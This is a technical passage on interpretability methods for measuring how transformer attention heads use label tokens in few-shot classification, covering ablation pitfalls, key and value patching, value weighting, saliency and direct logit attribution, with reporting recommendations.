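Blocking attention from the answer position to the label tokens, both before and after training, would be a more direct test. If this reduced accuracy much more after training than before, training would have made the model more dependent on the labels. If it reduced accuracy only slightly in both cases, most of the gain must have come from something else.

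### Does high attention mark the important heads?

Even if attention to labels causes part of the answer, the heads that attend most to labels may not be the ones that matter most. The best direct comparison of a head's attention with its effect on the answer comes from a different task. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) studies Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that chooses between answer options without generating text. Each option has a name and a description, and the model reads the option's score from a marker token in front of it. The marker plays a similar role to the answer position, and the name plays a similar role to a label.

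The researchers moved the names to the wrong descriptions and counted how often the model chose the option with the correct name over the one with the correct description. A version of Laya that they had fine-tuned did this on 66.9% of questions in their test sample. Blocking attention from the markers to the names in layers 14 to 17 of 28 cut the rate to 16.2% and barely changed accuracy when the names were in their proper places. Attention to the names therefore caused most of these errors.

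They then removed each of the 448 heads in turn and measured how much the score of the option with the correct name fell relative to the score of the option with the correct description. The rank correlation between this effect and the head's attention to the names was 0.01 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). For groups of four neighbouring layers, the correlation between average attention and the effect of blocking it was 0.73. Khan and colleagues call this result suggestive because there were only 13 groups and they overlapped.

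The two correlations come from different interventions. For the groups of layers, the researchers blocked only the attention to names. For single heads, they removed the entire output, including whatever the head copied from other tokens. A head in an early layer can have a large effect because later heads depend on its output, even if it doesn't attend to the names. Other heads make the correct name less likely, and many of the strongest are in layers 16 and 17, where attention to names is high. Blocking the attention to names in one head at a time would make the two correlations easier to compare.

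Even a better measure might not identify a few important heads. Removing the twenty heads with the largest effects lowered the error rate from 75.0% to 65.0% on types of question that the researchers hadn't used to choose the heads. Blocking the attention in all heads of layers 14 to 17 lowered it to 19.4%. The label-reading heads in Qwen3-4B also had small effects individually and a large effect together. But disabling six heads changed most answers in Yu and Ananiadou's experiments, so this pattern doesn't hold for every model and set of labels.

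High label mass is therefore a reasonable way to find layers worth testing, but not to rank the heads within them. The evidence comes from one small model of a different type, so applying this to language models that classify from demonstrations is an extrapolation.

### How ablations can mislead

The measured effect of removing a head is only as reliable as the method used to remove it. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) audited a program meant to remove attention heads from GPT-2 small, which has 144, and found that it didn't remove any.

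To ablate a head, the program set a slice of the attention layer's output to zero. The layer's output matrix has already mixed the contributions of all heads, so the slice contains something from every head. A correct ablation sets the head's own output to zero before the mixing. On a simple copying task, the effects from the two methods had a correlation of 0.06, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The faulty version still changed the model's predictions, so the error would not have been obvious.

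Accuracy can also hide an effect. GPT-2 small got none of Huang's arithmetic problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. On the copying task it was right 99.5% of the time, and ablating a head could considerably reduce the model's confidence without changing any answers. Huang instead used the log-probability of the correct answer, which can change in both cases.

Some of Crosbie and Shutova's results have this problem. Removing the top 1% of heads from Llama 3 8B lowered accuracy on the word pairs by 11.0 points with five demonstrations but only 3.2 with ten. The heads may be less important in longer prompts. But accuracy with ten demonstrations was 99.4% before the removal, so the correct labels may have scored far enough ahead of the others that losing the heads changed few answers. On the letter task, removing 3% of heads left accuracy at 51.5%, about the level of guessing,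 so removing more couldn't have shown much.

A third problem is the choice of comparison. Huang picked the five heads with the largest effects on half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.41 nats on average, compared with 0.03 for randomly chosen heads and 0.05 for other heads from the same layers. The five heads therefore clearly mattered for copying.

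But they also mattered for arithmetic. The effect on copying was larger by 0.14 nats, but about 8% of random sets of five heads had a difference at least that large. With more examples, the difference shrank to 0.06 nats, and 27% of random sets matched it. Four of the five heads were in the first two layers, where removing a head may disrupt almost anything the model does. Huang also warns that setting a head's output to zero puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, which can itself do damage.

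The studies of few-shot classification avoid several of these problems. Crosbie and Shutova replaced head outputs with averages instead of zeros and drew their random heads from the same layers as the induction heads. They also measured accuracy without demonstrations, which helps check for general damage. In both models, removing induction heads almost always lowered accuracy more with ten demonstrations than with none, while removing random heads showed no such pattern.

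## Which measurements show what attention scores leave out?

An attention score measures where a head reads, not what it copies from there. A head can keep the same scores but copy the opposite label when all the labels in the example prompt are flipped. Researchers need other measurements to see what a head copies and how that affects the answer.

### Swapping keys and values

Gao and Gao separated the role of the label tokens' keys, which affect the scores, from that of their values, which the heads copy. They ran the model on pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect and inserted keys or values from one run into the other, a technique known as patching.

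In one kind of pair, the two labels trade places throughout the prompt. In the other, one demonstration keeps its label but gets a sentence of the opposite class. Both changes make the original answer less likely. The table shows the change in its margin in Qwen3-4B, in nats, and how much of it Gao and Gao could reproduce by patching the label tokens' values or keys in the eight readers with the sharpest attention:

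| | Labels exchanged | One sentence changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole change | −7.18 | −2.87 |
| Values only, eight readers | −2.16 | +0.10 |
| Keys only, eight readers | +0.56 | −0.55 |

Exchanging the labels works mainly through the values, so the heads attend to much the same positions but copy different information. Changing a sentence works mainly through the keys. This alters how well the sentence matches the query, and attention moves to other labels.

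The eight readers account for only part of each effect. Patching the values of all heads in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 86% of the effect of exchanging the labels. Qwen's heads share keys and values in groups of four, and three of the 72 groups in these layers accounted for about half of the effect. For the changed sentence, patching the same layers reproduced 2.35 of the 2.87 nats. Gao and Gao attribute this to the keys in their main text, but their list of results reports it for keys and values together. The eight readers therefore give cleaner evidence for the keys, although they account for only a fifth of the effect.

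In a control where the new sentence had the same class and length as the old one, the margin changed by only 0.08 nats. This supports the view that the keys hold a sentence's class rather than its wording.

Exchanging the labels changes the margin by twice the part that depends on the demonstrations, so a change of 7.18 nats implies that this part is about 3.6 nats. That is five times the average margin that Gao and Gao report elsewhere for twelve demonstrations. These prompts were apparently much easier for the model, so the shares are more informative than the absolute sizes.

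Patching can also produce a large effect that reveals nothing about how the model works. Gao and Gao reproduced the full 7.18 nats by patching the keys and values at the label tokens in every layer, but this patch would reproduce the full difference in any transformer, even an untrained one. The two prompts differ only at the label tokens, so every other position starts with the same vector in both. In the first layer, the patch gives these positions the same keys and values to read as in the other prompt, so they compute the same outputs. The same is true in each later layer, so the model gives the same answer as it would for the other prompt. Only narrower patches, such as values without keys or a limited range of layers, test how the model works.

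A head can also fail to find the right label because the label tokens hold no usable key. Gao and Gao tried classes defined by rules about digits or the third letter of a word, and the models never learned to use them, however many demonstrations the prompt contained. On some prompts of this kind, accuracy rose from 50% to 71% after the researchers added a class signal by hand to the query and to the labels of its class, which later heads could then use. A CLA near chance can therefore come from missing information in earlier layers, even if the head can look up labels.

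Swapping the keys of two positions doesn't always change a model's answer. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the model sequences of 29 numbers in which the differences between neighbours begin to repeat. To continue a sequence, the model has to find the right earlier difference and add it to the last number. The researchers swapped the keys of two positions that hold unequal differences and left the value vectors in place. The number that fits the wrong difference became more likely, but the right number was still more likely. They infer that the value vectors also hold information about which difference comes next. Other positions may instead have already had a copy of the right difference.

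### Value-weighted attention

The simplest correction to an attention score is to multiply it by the length of what the head copies. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, introduced this for BERT, an older model that reads a text in both directions. If $W_O$ is the matrix that maps a head's output back to the residual stream, position $j$ contributes a vector of length

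$$\lVert a_j\, W_O v_j \rVert = a_j\, \lVert W_O v_j \rVert$$

Here is an invented head on the example prompt:

| | Attention score | Length of the copied vector | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| "positive" tokens | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| "negative" tokens | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| All other tokens | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The start marker gets 60% of the attention but accounts for only 15% of the total in the last column. The labels' share rises from 30% to 73%.

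BERT showed the same pattern on 992 Wikipedia passages. A separator token received a lot of attention but contributed little, because the vectors heads copied from it were short. Its attention scores and vector lengths had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely cancelled out. For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06, and the lengths in a typical head varied by about 22% around their mean.

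If label tokens behave like ordinary words, weighting attention by vector length should greatly change how labels compare with the attention sink. It should change how "positive" compares with "negative" much less, so CLA would stay roughly the same. However, frequent words tended to have shorter vectors in BERT, so a common label could lose some weight relative to a rare one.

(Wang and colleagues describe the method as multiplying attention by the length of the key vector. This seems to be a slip, since the key vector already enters the attention score.)

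For the number sequences, Chowdhury and colleagues used a variant that takes the length of the value vector before $W_O$ is applied. $W_O$ can stretch some directions and shrink others, so two value vectors of equal length may add very different amounts to the residual stream. Chowdhury and colleagues also multiplied each score by the head's causal effect. To measure that effect, they ran the model on a constant sequence, inserted the head's output from a normal sequence, and recorded how much more likely the expected number became.

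The five highest-scoring tokens, out of 59, were ones the model would need for the task, including the last number and the position with the right difference. The scores also weight each head by its causal effect, so this result can't be attributed to value weighting alone. Ranking the tokens by attention and causal effect alone might have produced the same top five.

The main weakness of value weighting is that it measures a vector's length but ignores its direction. The "positive" and "negative" tokens in the table have equally long vectors that may push the answer in opposite directions. A long vector may also consist mostly of information that both labels share, such as the fact that the token is a label. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) raise a similar objection to another measure based on size. In a classifier that detects malicious prompts, they found heads that favoured opposite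 answers and couldn't be told apart by size alone.

### Saliency

A saliency score multiplies attention by its effect on the model's error. The error is the loss $L$, the negative log-probability of the correct label. Let $a_{ij}^{(h)}$ be the score that head $h$ at position $i$ gives to position $j$. Wang and colleagues define the saliency of the connection in a layer as

$$I_{ij} = \left|\sum_h a_{ij}^{(h)}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_{ij}^{(h)}}\right|$$

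The derivative of the loss with respect to an attention score measures how fast the loss changes as the score changes. Multiplying the derivative by the score gives a rough estimate of how much the loss would change if that attention were removed.

Suppose a head's attention to a "positive" token is 0.10 and the derivative is −2. The product is −0.2, so removing this attention should raise the loss by about 0.2. If a second head's attention to the same token is 0.05 and the derivative is +4, the product is +0.2. The two products sum to zero, so the saliency is zero even though both heads affect the answer. Taking absolute values before adding would give 0.4. Wang and colleagues report quite similar results with this alternative.

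In GPT2-XL, they averaged the saliency over three groups of connections:

- from the text before a label to the label token
- from the label tokens to the answer position
- between all other pairs of tokens

In the early layers, saliency was high for connections from text to labels and low for those from labels to the answer. In the deep layers, roughly the second half of the model, the connections from labels to the answer dominated. Both kinds usually scored higher than the remaining connections. Wang and colleagues conclude that label tokens first collect information from the demonstrations and later pass it to the answer.

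A separate test supports the first half of this account. Stopping label tokens from attending to earlier text in the first five layers changed the model's answers considerably. Doing so in the last five layers had little effect, as did isolating random non-label tokens.

The averages for the three groups are per connection, so they are easy to misread. In the 100-token prompt, label tokens have 196 connections to earlier tokens, but the answer position has only four connections to labels. Even if the average label-to-answer connection had ten times the saliency of the average text-to-label connection, the text-to-label connections would still have almost five times as much in total. The third group has 4,750 connections, most of which probably do very little on any prompt, so a connection can easily score above that group's average.

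Saliency also depends on how certain the model is. With two labels, a small increase in the margin lowers the loss in proportion to the probability of the wrong label. That probability is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.0067 at a margin of 5 nats. A head whose attention has the same effect on the margin in both cases would have 75 times the saliency at a margin of 0. Average saliency therefore mostly reflects the prompts on which the model is undecided or wrong.

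The absolute value also removes the sign, so attention that causes a mistake counts as much as attention that prevents one. This matters most on a dataset like EmoC, where GPT2-XL was usually wrong. Keeping the sign and using the derivative of the margin instead of the loss would avoid both problems. This would still only estimate the effect of a small change in attention, which can be very different from the effect of removing all of it.

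### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution measures how much each component adds to the final answer. The residual stream at the answer position is the sum of the initial token vector $e$, the outputs $o_h$ of all heads and the outputs $f_l$ of all feed-forward networks. The margin therefore splits into one term for each:

$$\text{margin} = \frac{1}{\rho}\left(u \cdot e + \sum_h u \cdot o_h + \sum_l u \cdot f_l\right)$$

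As in the bound on a single head's contribution, $u$ is the direction that favours the correct label over the other, and $\rho$ is the scale of the final vector.

A head's output is a sum over positions, so its term can be split further to show what the head copied from each label. Suppose the head in the table adds 1 nat per unit of attention to "positive", subtracts 1 nat per unit of attention to "negative", and copies nothing relevant from elsewhere. Its contribution is 0.20 − 0.10, or +0.10 nats. If the labels swap places and the head still attends to the same positions, its contribution becomes −0.10 nats. The products of attention and vector length would be the same in both cases.

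Gao and Gao checked the calculation by adding up all the terms for each prompt. The sum differed from the model's actual margin by 0.045 nats on average in Qwen and 0.048 in SmolLM3. In theory the two are equal, so the difference probably comes from rounding in the models' 16-bit arithmetic. The check shows that the calculation includes every component, but not how the components depend on each other, because the sum would be correct for any transformer.

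In Qwen, the last six layers contribute most of the margin and most of its change when the query switches to the other class. Heads in these layers accounted for −1.12 nats of the total change of −1.33, and heads in layers 21 to 29, where most of the readers are, accounted for −0.36. The late feed-forward networks contributed +0.25.

By this measure the readers' layers supply about a quarter of the change, but patching suggests a much larger role. In another experiment, Gao and Gao changed the class of one demonstration's sentence and transferred only the outputs of twenty readers at the answer position. With rare words as labels, the full change lowered the margin by 1.80 nats, and transferring only these outputs lowered it by 1.08 nats, or 60% as much.

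They then held the inputs of later components fixed to trace how the readers' output reached the answer. About 25% of the effect passed through late attention heads, 39% through late feed-forward networks, and 36% through neither. Direct logit attribution assigns the effect of the first two routes to the last component that writes to the residual stream, even though the information came from the readers. In Llama-3.2-3B, by contrast, fixing the inputs of the late layers didn't reduce the readers' effect, so its readers seem to affect the answer without going through those layers.

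Removing a head with a large direct contribution also doesn't necessarily have a large effect. Gao and Gao predicted that removing the seven largest direct contributors in Qwen's late layers would lower the margin by 0.3 to 0.5 nats. The margin fell by 0.16 nats, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.56 to a rise of 0.24. Other components may have made up for the loss, but the interval is too wide to tell.

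The method is least reliable for early layers. Bouger and colleagues point out that intermediate layers represent information differently from the last layer, so comparing their outputs with the final direction $u$ can be misleading. For example, an early head might write the query's class in a form that has no direct effect on either label until a later layer converts it. The head's direct contribution would then be zero, even if the answer depended on that head.

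### Is attention an explanation?

Before in-context classification became common, researchers were already arguing about how to interpret attention. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks, which process a text word by word. The networks had a single attention layer before the output. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the attention should change the prediction.

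For the first test, they compared attention with two such measures: the gradient for each word and the effect of leaving the word out. The rank correlation between attention and the gradients was about 0.4 on film reviews from SST and about 0.1 on a set of newsgroup posts.

In the second test, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights of trained networks. One network rated a film review as negative while attending to the word "waste". They found another set of weights that put the attention on "was" and gave the same rating. Randomly shuffling the weights also barely changed the rating.

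In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the first result. They did not accept the second, because Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights by hand, separately for each text, without showing that a trained network would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one valid explanation without being the only one.

"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the networks needed attention at all, by forcing them to attend to every word equally. On SST, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) fell only from 0.831 to 0.822. If a network hardly needs attention, shuffling its attention weights is a weak test of whether attention explains its predictions.

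Next, they trained networks to match the original predictions while attending to different words. They gave the resulting weights to a simpler network that sees each word on its own. If the alternative weights were an equally good explanation, they should have been equally useful there:

| Weights given to the simpler network | SST | Diabetes | Anemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.812 | 0.404 | 0.873 |
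| From the original network | 0.824 | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| From the network trained to attend elsewhere | 0.592 | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The numbers are F1 scores, and the diabetes and anemia datasets consist of hospital records. The alternative weights did much worse than the original attention on SST and diabetes but equally well on anemia. So in most of these tests, the original attention contained information about which words matter, but this doesn't show that it fully explains the prediction.

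Neither study's results transfer directly to label tokens in language models, which have hundreds or thousands of heads across many layers. But one of Jain and Wallace's comparisons is still relevant. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simpler one that doesn't mix information between words, the correlation between attention and gradients on SST rose from about 0.4 to 0.69. Language models also mix information between words, so the vector at a label token contains information about the review before it, and attention to that position needn't mean the head uses the label.

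Jain and Wallace pointed out that recurrent networks could give the same answer with different attention. Gao and Gao's exchanged labels show the opposite problem, that language models can give opposite answers with similar attention because the value vectors have changed.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to editing attention by hand also applies to experiments that cut connections to label tokens. This is one more reason to compare those cuts with equally large cuts elsewhere.

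*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions why anyone would use attention to rank input words when saliency methods exist for that purpose. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, does not expect the debate to end soon. Studies of label tokens usually aim to find out which heads carry label information and where they get it, which a ranking of the input words can't show.

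### What to report

A study of attention to label tokens is much easier to interpret if it includes the following:

- Label mass next to CLA.
- The values for individual heads. A plot of each head's label mass against its CLA shows whether an average comes from a few strong heads or many weak ones.
- The chance level, calculated from the labels in each prompt, and the share of prompts that lack the correct label.
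- Results on prompts that played no part in choosing the heads.
- At least one causal test of the chosen heads as a group, with random heads from the same layers for comparison. Patching in the label tokens' values from a prompt with exchanged labels is a good choice, because it changes what the heads copy and leaves their attention scores in that layer as they were.
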